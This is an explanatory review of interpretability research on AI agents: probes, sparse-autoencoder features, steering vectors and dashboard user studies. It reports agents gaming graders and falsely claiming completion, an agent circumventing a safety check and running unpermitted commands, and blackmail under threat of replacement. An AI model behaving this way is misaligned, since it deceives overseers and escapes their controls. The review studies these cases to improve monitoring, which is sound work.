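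In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), working at the bank Barclays, trained probes on GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B to predict something narrower, whether the next step needed a tool call. The probes used the average of the activations over the last 32 tokens before the model wrote anything. Plain probes on the residual stream were right 81.8% of the time for GPT-OSS and 81.0% for Gemma. About half the steps needed a tool, so guessing would be right roughly 50% of the time.

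The dataset's reference solution determined whether a step "needed" a tool. The probes therefore learned to predict whether the task called for a tool, which isn't necessarily whether the model was about to call one. When the researchers replayed the tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool at 34% of the steps that needed one. The feature-based version of the probe flagged about 75% of these omissions, but it also flagged 74% of all steps that needed a tool. It was apparently about as likely to flag such a step whether or not the model went on to make the call.

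Such a probe can still help the user notice that a tool call is missing. But this is information about the task, and a language model might get it by reading the same conversation. Tatsat and Shater didn't train a text reader to test this. They compare their method with log-reading monitors only in general terms and don't measure how those monitors perform.

On a second benchmark, the probes agreed with the reference solutions in 78% to 88% of steps without retraining. The paper's error rates imply that about 88% of those steps needed a tool, so a monitor that always predicted "tool needed" would have done at least as well as any of the probes.

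### Why the more readable probe predicted less well

Tatsat and Shater built their main monitor from sparse autoencoder features, because a user can look up the features behind a warning. This monitor was less accurate than the plain probe, with 75.3% versus 81.8% for GPT-OSS and 71.4% versus 81.0% for Gemma.

An autoencoder rebuilds an activation only approximately. With feature strengths $f_1, f_2, \dots$, feature directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$ and a leftover *e*, the activation is

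$$a = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + e$$

A plain probe with weights *w* computes

$$w \cdot a = f_1 (w \cdot d_1) + f_2 (w \cdot d_2) + \dots + w \cdot e$$

A probe on the features has only the *f* values, so it can't use the last term. If the activation is (3, 1) and the autoencoder rebuilds it as (3, 0), the leftover is (0, 1). The plain probe can easily detect a property that depends on the second number, but the probe on the features may miss it.

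The researchers' general explanation is that the original activations keep more information. Two details of the set-up may have made the loss larger. The feature-based probe used only 200 selected features for GPT-OSS and 2,000 for Gemma. Its features also came from applying public autoencoders to activations averaged over 32 tokens, although autoencoders are normally trained on single-token activations. On the second benchmark, the plain probe was better for Gemma but slightly worse for GPT-OSS, so its advantage may not hold everywhere.

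Some of the features were also hard to interpret. For GPT-OSS, the strongest predictors of a tool call had labels such as "mathematical expressions, numbers" and "legal and formal language". A user who saw these beside a warning would learn little about why the agent needed a tool. The labels made more sense for a second probe, which estimated how risky the next tool call would be. Several of Gemma's top features for this probe concerned passwords and logging in.

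To check whether the features mattered, the researchers set the top ten to zero for GPT-OSS, which reversed the probe's decision in four of ten steps. For Gemma, removing 200 features reversed the decision in one in ten. This shows which features the monitor depends on, but not what makes the agent call a tool, because the edit wasn't applied to the model itself.

This suggests that a dashboard should use the plain probe to raise the alarm and show features only when the user clicks on the alarm. It should present the features as possible explanations, because the alarm didn't come from them. Showing a text reader's prediction next to the probe's score would also help the user see when the two disagree.

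### When a high reward-hacking score doesn't lead to cheating

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Falcon models on ordinary data, examples of reward hacking, or a mixture of the two. They then ran the models as agents in a version of ALFWorld modified to include actions that allow cheating, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that the task is complete.

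The readout came from a classifier on sparse autoencoder features, trained to tell the model fine-tuned on reward hacking from the one fine-tuned on ordinary data. It gave every token of the agent's reasoning a score between 0 and 1. The results for Qwen show the problem with treating this as a risk score:

| Reward-hacking share of the training data | Average score | Steps with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
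| None | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| All | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The highest-scoring version rarely cheated, while the lowest-scoring one cheated more often than three of the others. The classifier had learned to recognise a kind of training rather than an agent that is about to cheat.

Wilhelm and Kao also tried to predict the next action. They measured average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged steps that are bad, averaged over thresholds. Bad actions of any kind followed 53.0% of Qwen's steps, so flagging steps at random would give an average precision of about 53.0%. The activation score alone raised this to only 54.9%. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, raised it to 63.2%. Combining the internal readings with information about the situation, such as the step number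 and the previous action, gave 69.3%.

For outright exploits, the activation score was more useful. Flagging the 20% of steps with the highest scores caught 68% of exploits, although only about one in twelve flagged steps preceded an exploit. The test pooled all five versions of Qwen, and most exploits came from one of them, so the classifier could do fairly well by recognising that version. Within that version, the activation score still ranked exploits well (an AUROC of 83%), but that figure is for the best of several reasoning lengths and is based on only 39 exploits.

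The researchers tested predictions from the situation alone, but these used only a few simple facts, and no language model read the transcript. Entropy, like the measures behind VoS, requires token probabilities but not activations.

In the paper's steering test, Wilhelm and Kao subtracted the reward-hacking direction throughout the run. In the 10% and 50% versions of Qwen, the score the agent earned by cheating without real success fell by 2.0 and 2.2 points, and the agent chose the easy grader and falsely claimed completion less often. Applying the same change only when a detector fired worked less consistently. The published effects are selected cases and don't include the change in real task success, so the agent may simply have done less of everything. Wilhelm and Kao describe the test as a probe of whether the direction matters, not as a fix.

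### A guilt feature in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes feature readings on a much more capable agent. Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training, recorded the highest value of each chosen feature in each transcript, and flagged the transcript if that value was in the top 1% of a comparison set. Software and people then reviewed the flagged transcripts, much as they later did for Mythos 5, and set aside those in which the model was only reading about the feature's concept or writing fiction.

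In one episode, the task required deleting files, but a bug had left the agent without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. While it was considering this workaround, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. In another, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the agent searched for the criteria that would decide its score. In a third, features for security bypass and stealthy investigation were active while the agent found a way to run commands that its tools didn't offer.

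The readings were useful for leading reviewers to episodes worth examining, but each transcript already shows what the agent did. The guilt feature seems to show, in addition, that the model regarded emptying the files as wrong. This interpretation depends entirely on the feature's label, which is a guess from examples. A feature that responds to stories about guilt might also respond to any mention of a rule and a way around it, without representing any judgement about whether the workaround is acceptable.

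In another episode in the system card, a safety check blocked something the agent tried to put in a script, and the agent planned a way around the block. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, although the text didn't mention concealment. A verbalizer, whose output can include false details, instead described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the circumvention but not a belief that it was wrong. The same doubt could apply to the guilt label in the file episode.

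Anthropic studied early versions of the model, so the final version may behave differently. Anthropic also ran steering experiments, some with directions for emotions, to test how such directions affect behaviour.

Tracking many features means that some ordinary transcripts will also reach the top 1% by chance. The published episodes are striking examples from what remained after filtering, and they don't show how often the guilt feature is active when an agent does nothing questionable.

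Researchers could check the guilt feature's label by running the file task again with an instruction that explicitly allows the agent to empty the files. If the feature stayed just as active, the label would be misleading. If it became much weaker, that would be decent evidence that the feature responds to breaking a restriction, but not that anything like guilt influenced the action.

### Does the Jacobian lens work on other models?

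A readout can also fail when applied to another model. In the failed replication on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the next token at all 11 layers of the smallest version. On a version about three times as large, it roughly tied with the logit lens at one of 23 layers and was worse at the other 22.

That measure is somewhat unfair to the Jacobian lens, which is meant to show concepts the model may use later. If the lens displayed "spiders" just before the model wrote "eight", that would count as a failure. But the lens also did worse at predicting the next five tokens, where it should have had an advantage. In the larger model, the gap was wider for tokens further ahead.

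The experimenter fitted the lens on only 30 passages, compared with 1,000 in the original work. Fitting it on 150 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each passage improved the early layers by about a factor of 20, but they were still far behind.

One variant, which kept only the largest 1% of the lens's numbers, appeared to score best at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all filler such as commas. Common tokens are often the right answer, so a lens can score well while showing nothing about the prompt. Checking the top tokens as well as the score would help catch this problem when testing a lens for a dashboard.

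GPT-2 may be an unusual case. Earlier work found that the logit lens performs particularly well on it, which leaves less to correct. Anthropic's invited outside reviewer reproduced several of the original findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens fitted on just 25 short passages. These results suggest that the method carries over to some larger models but needs to be checked on each new one.

Even a working lens has to reveal more than the transcript does. A commenter on that review tested a ready-made lens for Qwen2.5-7B on a model that followed hints without mentioning them. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, compared with 0.690 for a simple classifier based on word counts. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance for calling the lens better.

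## Do internal changes make an agent act as intended?

Suppose the user of the booking agent wants it to ask Ben before booking, so at the start of step three she adds a vector for asking. If the agent then asks, the edit worked in this run. She would also want to know whether the agent still books straight away when Ben has already agreed, and whether the run ends with a meeting at a suitable time. There is fairly convincing evidence that steering can change an agent's next action, but much weaker evidence that the change makes the agent do its job better.

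### Switching the agent to another tool

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, compute one vector for each tool. They take two or three requests that should lead to that tool, run the model on each, and average the activations at the last token of the prompt. To steer from tool A to tool B, they subtract A's vector from B's and add a fraction of the difference to the activation for a new request:

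$$a' = a + 0.7\,(v_B - v_A)$$

For example, suppose the vector for a booking tool is (3, 1) and the vector for a tool that messages Ben is (1, 4). Subtracting the first from the second gives (−2, 3). Adding 0.7 times that difference, or (−1.4, 2.1), to an activation of (3, 1.2) gives (1.6, 3.3), which is much closer to the messaging tool's vector. The edit happens once, before the model writes anything.

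The researchers tested eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on 210 ordered pairs of tools, drawn from a list of 15 invented ones. Steering made the models write the target tool's full name in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. Without steering, they did so in at most 1% of pairs. Random vectors of the same length switched at most three of the 210 pairs in the models where the researchers tried them.

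Many of the failures occur because the main experiment steers at the last layer, where the edit affects only the first token of the answer. Four of the tools have names that start with "get", and once the model has written "get", it completes the name from the unedited prompt. If the booking agent had tools called `book_meeting` and `book_room`, this method couldn't switch it from one to the other. Because some tool names start the same way, steering could reach at most 165 of the 210 pairs, and the three strongest models switched 161 to 163 of them. With 150 tools, success fell to 20–25% on the three models tested.

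At the last layer, steering also worked on fewer pairs than a much simpler method, writing the target's first token into the answer. This was true on every model. Wu and colleagues also tested steering after removing the part of the direction that directly raises the score of the target's name and restoring the vector's original length. At least 92% of the switches remained at the middle layers where the direction had its biggest advantage, whereas at most two of 210 pairs still switched at the last layer. The direction at the middle layers therefore affects something the model uses to choose a tool, although steering there was less effective overall than at the last layer.

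These figures measure control over which tool the model names. Most of the target tools were deliberately wrong for the request, such as a news tool for a weather question, and the researchers didn't score whether the steered calls were useful. In stored customer-service conversations, steering switched the tool in 31% to 43% of individual calls. Wu and colleagues haven't tested steering in an agent that keeps running after the switched call.

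### Turning tool calls on and off

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, steer whether a model calls a tool at all. They count a model as needing a tool for a question if it gets the question wrong at least once in ten tries without tools. They gave four models a calculator or a search tool, and the models' decisions didn't match their needs for 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones.

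They trained a probe to predict whether the model would call a tool, and steered along the probe's direction in the cases where the model had decided wrongly. The table shows how often this reversed the decision:

| Questions | Model | Stopped an unneeded call | Started a needed call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | Qwen3-8B | 94.5% | 100% |
| Factual | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1% | 98.4% |
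| Factual | Qwen3-8B | 97.0% | 66.2% |

These effects are very strong, but the test was easy. The researchers tried several steering strengths and steered only wrong decisions. With only two options, calling and not calling, reversing a wrong decision always corrects it. The same edit would presumably reverse many correct decisions too, but the published results don't include any attempts to steer correct decisions.

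Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, also measured whether the agent's answers were right. Their agents work in several turns and begin each with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". The researchers compute a steering vector by subtracting the average activation at tool headings from the average at reasoning headings, and they add it just as the model begins a new heading.

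On maths problems, this cut Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls from 1.93 per problem to 0.35, while accuracy fell only from 51.0% to 48.3%, which suggests that many of those calls were unnecessary. On questions that require up-to-date information, calls fell less, from 2.05 to 1.50, but accuracy dropped from 56% to 45%. Removing the direction from the activations made the agents call tools more often. Across five models and two kinds of question, accuracy fell in all 20 comparisons, whether the change increased or reduced tool calls.

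Missing tool results can't explain the whole loss of accuracy. On the questions about current information, Mistral-Nemo made 1.2 calls per question with or without steering, but its accuracy was 59% without steering and 47% with it. Steering may have damaged something other than the decision to call a tool. The drop may instead come from the prompt, because the method needs one that asks for headings and the unsteered baseline seems to have used a different one.

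### Where the changed decisions end up

The booking agent can call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly or decline. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) introduces SAKIKO, a method that tracks which of these four actions the agent switches to when its decision changes.

In one method, researchers first run the model without steering and sort its mistakes into types, such as calling a tool when it should have declined. They give each common type its own steering direction. A linear classifier on the last token's activation then estimates whether a new case resembles one of these mistakes. If its confidence passes a threshold, the software runs the prompt again and adds the matching direction at an earlier layer. Otherwise, it keeps the original decision.

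In a test on Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, the detector triggered steering in 293 cases:

| Decision before steering | Decision after steering | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 107 |
| Wrong | Same mistake | 47 |
| Wrong | Different mistake | 46 |
| Right | Still right | 41 |
| Right | Wrong | 52 |

Steering corrected 107 decisions but broke 52 of the 93 correct ones it touched, or 56%. In another 46 cases it replaced one mistake with a different one, which doesn't change the accuracy score. The net gain of 55 decisions would look like a success on its own, especially since a random direction and the reversed direction each gained only 14.

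As an example of the second kind of failure, suppose Ben has blocked out his whole week, so the agent should decline. Before steering, the probabilities are 0.55 for booking, 0.25 for asking a question, 0.15 for declining and 0.05 for answering directly. A vector that lowers booking to 0.10 and leaves the other three in proportion would raise asking to 0.50, declining to 0.30 and answering to 0.10. The agent would then most likely ask a pointless question, but a dashboard that tracked only the probability of booking would show a large improvement.

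The net gain from steering also depends on the mix of right and wrong decisions it is applied to. In the Phi-3.5 test, the detector fired on 200 wrong decisions and 93 right ones. If those counts were swapped and the rates stayed the same, steering would fix about 50 decisions and break about 112, a net loss of 62. Vasudev and colleagues use the same arithmetic for inserted messages. At these rates, steering helps only if more than about 51% of the decisions it is applied to are wrong. Raising the detector's threshold to 0.9 wouldn't solve the problem, because steering would still break more than half of the correct decisions the detector flagged.

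Li and Li then tested three other models under stricter rules, fixing the vectors, thresholds and pass criteria before opening the test data. They studied only one type of mistake, calling a tool when the model should have declined. On all three models, the real direction beat all 59 random directions of the same strength, but only Qwen3-8B met all ten criteria. Steering corrected 38 of Qwen3-8B's 87 mistakes, turned 14 into different mistakes, and broke none of its 211 correct decisions. However, the detector intervened on only six of those 211, so the real breakage rate among correct decisions it intervenes on could be as high as 39%.

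Qwen3-4B had almost the same net gain as Qwen3-8B, 39 decisions compared with 40, but 27 of the 64 mistakes that changed became different mistakes. Li and Li couldn't rule out that a changed mistake was just as likely to stay wrong as to become right, so they did not call this a repair. They reached the same conclusion about Gemma-2-9B, where only 27 mistakes changed.

On two models from an earlier round, the steering directions did no better than random directions. For Mistral-7B, steering along the real direction gained 12 decisions, while steering along random ones gained 29 on average. A user who tried only the real direction would have seen an improvement and attributed it to the concept named in the direction's label.

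These results all concern a single decision. Li and Li compared the probabilities that the model gave to four prepared responses, so they did not run any tools or test any later steps.

### Steering over several rounds of tool use

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let the steered agent continue to a final answer to see whether steering could stop it from passing on a tool's errors. The agent solved arithmetic problems with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return wrong numbers, and it could use the tool for up to four rounds before answering.

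There was good reason to think so. A probe on the activations after the first tool result could tell wrong results from correct ones almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 99.3%), even in runs where the agent accepted both. The researchers averaged the activations after wrong results, subtracted the average after correct ones, and added this direction from the first tool result onwards. These are the results for Qwen3-30B on 100 new problems:

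| Steering strength | Repeats the wrong number | Correct answer | No usable answer | Correct answer with a working tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 23% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 45% | 29% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 18% | 0% | 99% |
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 38% | 10% |

At the strongest setting, the agent repeated wrong numbers least often, but it solved only 2% of the problems. In 38% of runs it gave no usable answer, and in most of the rest it gave a different wrong answer. It also became nearly useless when the tool was working.

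A strength of 0.25 looks better, but six more correct answers out of 100 could easily be chance. Without any tool, Qwen3-30B solved about 66% of the full set of 300 problems, so even at this strength it would have done far better by ignoring the tool.

Steering Gemma-4-31B in the intended direction at a strength of 0.25 lowered accuracy from 17% to 7%. Steering it in the opposite direction, towards the activations for correct results, raised accuracy to 36% at a strength of −0.5. The agent repeated the wrong number about equally often in both cases. A user who turned up a slider labelled "distrust the tool" would therefore have made the agent less accurate. With GPT-OSS-20B, full-strength steering lowered the share of repeated wrong numbers from 46% to 31%, but unusable answers rose from 23% to 41% and accuracy hardly changed.

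These are the most relevant results for agent runs because they include task performance. They also show why a user can't judge whether steering helped from a test that only counts the unwanted behaviour, like the reward-hacking test described earlier. Yang and colleagues didn't vary the step at which steering starts, so a shorter or later edit might do less damage.

### When steering towards calm makes an agent more destructive

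A readable label can also lead someone to make the wrong edit. In the system card that describes the guilt feature, Anthropic reports that steering Claude Mythos Preview towards calm or other positive states made it deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Someone who sees a high frustration score in an agent about to delete files might reasonably turn up "calm", which could make the deletion more likely.

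This seems to conflict with Anthropic's earlier experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where steering towards desperation made the model more likely to blackmail someone or cheat on a coding task, and steering towards calm made it less likely.

Both findings could be right, because the models and the situations differ. In the earlier tests, the model was under pressure, for example because it was about to be replaced or couldn't pass its coding tests honestly. Calm may weaken whatever pushes the model to act badly under pressure. In the later tests, the danger was that the model would act without enough thought, and calm may also weaken whatever makes it check a command before running it. If so, turning up "calm" in a booking agent that seemed anxious about a double booking could lead it to skip checking Ben's calendar.

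This explanation is a guess, but researchers could test it by keeping the written reasoning fixed, steering only while the model writes its action, and counting the destructive actions. If steering no longer increased them, the shorter deliberation would be the likely cause of the original increase. If it still did, steering toward calm would be affecting the choice of action more directly.

A tool's user cannot predict from the label "calm" or "desperate" what an agent will do when software adds that direction in the middle of a task, and the two labels do not mark the safe and unsafe ends of one slider.

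### Why a probe can be accurate where steering fails

The effect of a small edit on the score of an action is roughly

$$\text{change in score} \approx \alpha\,(g \cdot v)$$

where *v* is the direction, α the strength, and *g* a list of how sensitive the action's score is to each number in the activation. A probe's accuracy depends on whether *v* separates the examples, and *g* plays no part in it.

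Suppose an activation has two numbers, both of which are 1 when the agent is about to book and 0 otherwise, and the later layers use only the second, so that *g* = (0, 4). A probe that reads only the first number has *v* = (1, 0) and is right every time. But $g \cdot v$ = 0, so steering along *v* doesn't change the score, while steering along (0, 1) changes it by 4α.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found a similar mismatch in Gemma-2-2B. A trained probe classified activations with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. As a better guide, Billa uses how often the logit lens's top word at a given layer is the correct answer. For 24 simple concepts, such as which continent a place is in, the highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer predicted how strongly steering could change the answer, with a rank correlation between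 0.86 and 0.91 on five models.

The method can also help choose which layer to steer. Billa tried to make Gemma answer "Paris" to prompts whose correct answer is London. Steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect. Steering at layer 22, chosen using the lens, made the model write that Big Ben is in "the heart of Paris, France".

This test takes little compute to run before steering, but it probably won't transfer easily to agents. The main tests all had one-word answers. Steering changes such answers largely by making the word more likely, which is very close to what the logit lens measures. A behavior such as asking Ben before booking can't be measured as a single word. The correlation is also inflated by concepts that the lens can't read at all and that steering can't change. Without them, it falls to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models, though it stays above 0.8 on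 the larger ones. For one group of geography questions, steering at the recommended layer had only 0.1% of the effect of steering at the best layer.

Wu and colleagues found that steering still worked at middle layers after they removed the part that directly promotes the tool's name. This is another reason to consider a low score on Billa's test weak grounds for giving up on steering an agent's decisions.

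Li and Li found a similar mismatch when they corrected tool decisions in Qwen2.5-7B. Their probe was about equally accurate from layers 16 to 22, but the net gain from steering rose from 13 decisions at layer 16 to 46 a few layers later. The vector computed from the data was also nearly seven times as long at the later layer, so the larger edit may explain part of the difference.

The most discussed example is a study by Cheng and colleagues, who trained one probe to predict whether the model needs a tool and another to predict whether it will call one. Both worked reasonably well at many layers, especially on arithmetic. But at the last token in the late layers, just before the model writes its answer, the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between them was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions. When the researchers traced individual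 cases through two of the smaller models, the need probe was usually right when the model made the wrong decision. They call this a "knowing-doing gap".

The gap in behaviour is real, but "knowing" may be too strong a word. On arithmetic, a probe could do well by detecting that an expression is long, even if the model represents nothing about its own limits. The perpendicular directions aren't very surprising, because the two labels disagree in up to half of the cases and probes trained on them should therefore differ.

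A more direct test would be to steer along the need direction and count tool calls. If the calls didn't change, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't use the information. Cheng and colleagues decided against steering with this probe because no output directly shows what the model believes about its needs. That is true, but the calls would show whether this belief affects what the model does.

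### Prompts and other simple alternatives

A user who only wants to change how the agent acts can often do so without steering. Cheng and colleagues controlled the output with their need probe, which reads activations but doesn't change them. If the probe predicted that the model needed a tool, software forced the token that begins a tool call. Otherwise, it blocked that token. This reduced Qwen3-8B's mismatched decisions from 41.6% to 9.4% on new arithmetic questions and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions.

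Li and Li compared steering with a simpler method, adding a fixed amount to the scores of the model's possible actions. On Qwen3-8B, the simpler method corrected 37 mistakes to steering's 38, but it turned 21 mistakes into different ones, compared with 14 for steering. On Qwen3-4B, it corrected 44 mistakes to steering's 37, but it made six correct decisions wrong, compared with one for steering. None of the differences they tested was statistically significant, and which method did better varied by model.

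Yang and colleagues also prompted agents to check a tool's result in a different way if it conflicted with what they knew or could work out. Averaged over six models, this lowered the rate of repeating the code tool's wrong numbers from 40.2% to 30.4%, and accuracy with a working tool stayed above 99%. Steering Qwen3-30B at a strength of 0.25 lowered the model's rate of repeating wrong numbers from 58% to 45%. The reductions are similar in size, but they are only loosely comparable because the models and problem sets differ, and the prompt results don't include accuracy when the tool was wrong. The prompt helped much less with web search, where it lowered the rate of repeating planted errors from 75.4% to 70.0%.

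Prompts can have side effects too. When Cheng and colleagues first asked a model whether it needed a tool, its yes-or-no answers were only weakly related to whether it actually needed one. In up to 49% of cases, asking the question also changed whether the model went on to call a tool.

So far, steering hasn't shown a clear advantage over these methods for getting an agent to take a particular action. The case for using it in experiments is stronger. Suppose a researcher wants to know how an agent would behave if it didn't suspect a test. Inserting "this is not a test" would probably make the agent more suspicious, but she can steer against the direction for being tested without changing the text. The result is valid only if the model doesn't react to the steering itself.

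### When the model notices the change

Models can sometimes detect changes to their activations. The Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested could often report an injected concept if the prompt explained how to detect one. *Steering Awareness* shows that training can make models better at this. Models used in ordinary agent work usually have neither this training nor such a prompt, so most will probably not mention an edit, though they may still have detected it.

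This makes a run harder to interpret after an edit. Suppose the user adds a direction for "ask permission" and the booking agent asks Ben. The direction may have made asking more likely, as she intended, or the agent may have become more cautious because something in its context was no longer consistent. The agent would ask Ben in either case, but the vector's label suggests the first explanation.

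A matched control can help show whether a direction's content caused the change in behavior. If a direction for an unrelated concept makes the agent ask Ben just as often, the content of the original direction wasn't the reason. Random directions have another weakness as controls here, because the model may be less likely to detect them.

She could also ask the agent whether anything seemed unusual, ideally in a separate branch that keeps the altered key-value cache, so that the question doesn't affect the main run. If the agent answers "yes", she should check how often it also answers "yes" in unsteered branches. She would learn little from a "no", because Qwen often missed injections too.

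## Do people judge and decide better with these tools?

Even if the readings are accurate and steering works, the booking agent's user could look at the wrong score, misread it, or notice a problem and approve the booking anyway. Researchers therefore have to test a tool on people to find out whether it helps. They can measure whether the user likes the tool and whether it changes her trust in the agent. They can also measure whether she judges the agent more accurately, for example by predicting that it is about to book without asking, and whether she makes better decisions, by stopping bad bookings and letting good ones through.

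How much people like and trust a tool is the easiest thing to measure because it takes only a questionnaire. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warned against relying on such measures to evaluate tools that explain AI systems.

Measuring only speed can make a tool look more successful than it is, because accuracy doesn't always improve too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) presents a new text display for checking a web-browsing agent's answers. It lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with the new display, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right (0.85). These estimates are rough because the test had only 12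 participants.

### The MIT randomised study

The best evidence on displays of activations comes from a study of the MIT Media Lab interface, with its sunburst and six trait scores. Karny and colleagues recruited 246 people online, and each completed two sessions. In each session, participants read a chatbot's system prompt and rated how strongly they expected the chatbot to show each trait, from −10 to 10. They then chatted with it for ten minutes and rated the traits again. One session used an ordinary assistant and the other a role-playing character, with the order balanced across participants.

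The first session measured how well each person did without seeing any scores. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. A control group of 81 saw only definitions of the traits, 85 people saw a static sunburst chart computed once from the system prompt, and 80 used the full interface, which updated after every message.

The error measure compares a participant's six ratings, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with the chatbot's internal scores:

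$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}(\text{rating}_t - \text{score}_t)^2}$$

Squaring gives large misses extra weight. Someone who is off by 0.2 on five traits and by 1.2 on the sixth has an error of 0.52, although their average miss is 0.37. The main comparison used the ratings after the chat and each trait's average score over the conversation.

In the first session, this error averaged 0.64 for the assistant and 0.69 for the role-playing character. Measured against the scores from the system prompt, the error rose after the chat, from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the character.

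In the second session, people with either display had a lower average error than the control group (d = −0.36, p = 0.008), and people with the updating display had a lower average error than those with the static one (d = −0.32, p = 0.037). Here *d* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.36 means that a random person with a display would have a lower error than a random person without one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the display had no effect. The displays helped mostly in conversations with the role-playing character, whose scores changed more.

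The advantage of the updating display is less certain than the advantage of having any display. It appeared when the researchers compared ratings with the average score, but not when they used the first or last score. They had good reason to prefer the average because participants rated a whole conversation, but they recommend that replications preregister their hypotheses. The updating condition also added the drift panel and the pulsing cues, so it is unclear which part helped.

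The displays may also have limited overconfidence. Over the study, the control group's ratings of their own ability to predict the chatbot rose by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.046), and their trust rose by 0.27 points. People with displays showed no such increase. This evidence is weaker than the results on error because Karny and colleagues report the change within each group, but not a test of the difference between groups.

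### When the display contains the answer

The study's main weakness is that it used the internal score shown on the display as the "correct" answer. A participant could therefore reduce her error by reading the display accurately, without learning anything about how the chatbot behaved.

Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, so they couldn't just copy a number from the screen. This is partly right, because the static sunburst never showed the average and users of the updating display had to combine many readings. However, the drift panel plots a trait's score at every turn, and it isn't hard to estimate the average of a dozen dots by eye. The displays also had their largest effect (d = −0.49) on the ratings before the chat, when the sunburst beside the form showed exactly the scores that counted as correct. The researchers treat that result mainly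 as a check that people understood the chart.

People with a display can also look better calibrated just because they have learned what range the scores fall in. Suppose two users both find a chatbot quite empathetic, and its average empathy score is 0.3. The first has no display and rates it 0.8, an error of 0.5. The second has seen that the score never goes above 0.4, so she rates it 0.35, an error of 0.05.

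One participant's conversation shows why the choice of standard matters. The participant asked the role-playing character for advice about making friends and getting into audiobook narration, ignored the display, and judged the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" from its replies. The empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38, so the researchers counted the participant's top empathy rating as a very large error. But they also say the replies read as supportive on the surface. If the question is how the chatbot treated this person, the rating may well have been right and the score wrong.

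In another conversation, a participant with the static sunburst saw a slightly positive empathy score but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The hidden score agreed with the text. It had dropped to −0.65 after a question about retirement savings, close to the participant's final rating of −0.7.

In a separate validation, the scores closely followed how strongly a system prompt asked for each trait, which makes the results more credible. But the validation didn't compare the scores with the model's replies. The study therefore shows that people with the display estimated the model's internal scores better, which is not quite the same as judging its behaviour better.

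The researchers logged every conversation, so someone could test this without recruiting new chatbot users. Several raters who haven't seen the scores could read the conversations and rate the six traits in the replies. If the judgements of people with displays were also closer to these ratings, the display would have improved their judgement of behaviour. If their judgements were closer only to the internal scores, most of the gain probably came from reading the chart.

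The study didn't measure whether people acted better. Participants chatted and gave ratings but had no harmful reply to reject or decision to make.

### Neural Transparency and the problem with more trust

In an earlier study by the same team, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people each wrote a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot. They predicted the chatbot's traits, and then 42 of them saw a sunburst chart of its scores while the rest saw only definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with the chatbot and could revise the prompt.

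The predictions differed significantly from the internal scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic and much less serious. They made these predictions before anyone saw the sunburst, so the result suggests that people may need the tool but doesn't show that it helps them.

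The size of the problem is also unclear. Predictions and scores were positively correlated for all 15 traits (0.68 for empathy), so people had a reasonable idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait. Participants answered on a coarse scale that the researchers then converted, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have made the predictions look too extreme. Some scores were also weak measures of their traits. In the validation test, the trait level requested in the prompt explained at least 73% of the variation in five of the eight scores, but only 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement and 34% for hallucination.

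People rated the sunburst 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to use it again, but it didn't change what they did. Both groups wrote about 1.6 prompts on average, their final chatbots had similar scores, and they were about equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. This may have been a poor test of the tool's effect on design, because both groups were already very satisfied with their chatbots and had little reason to revise them.

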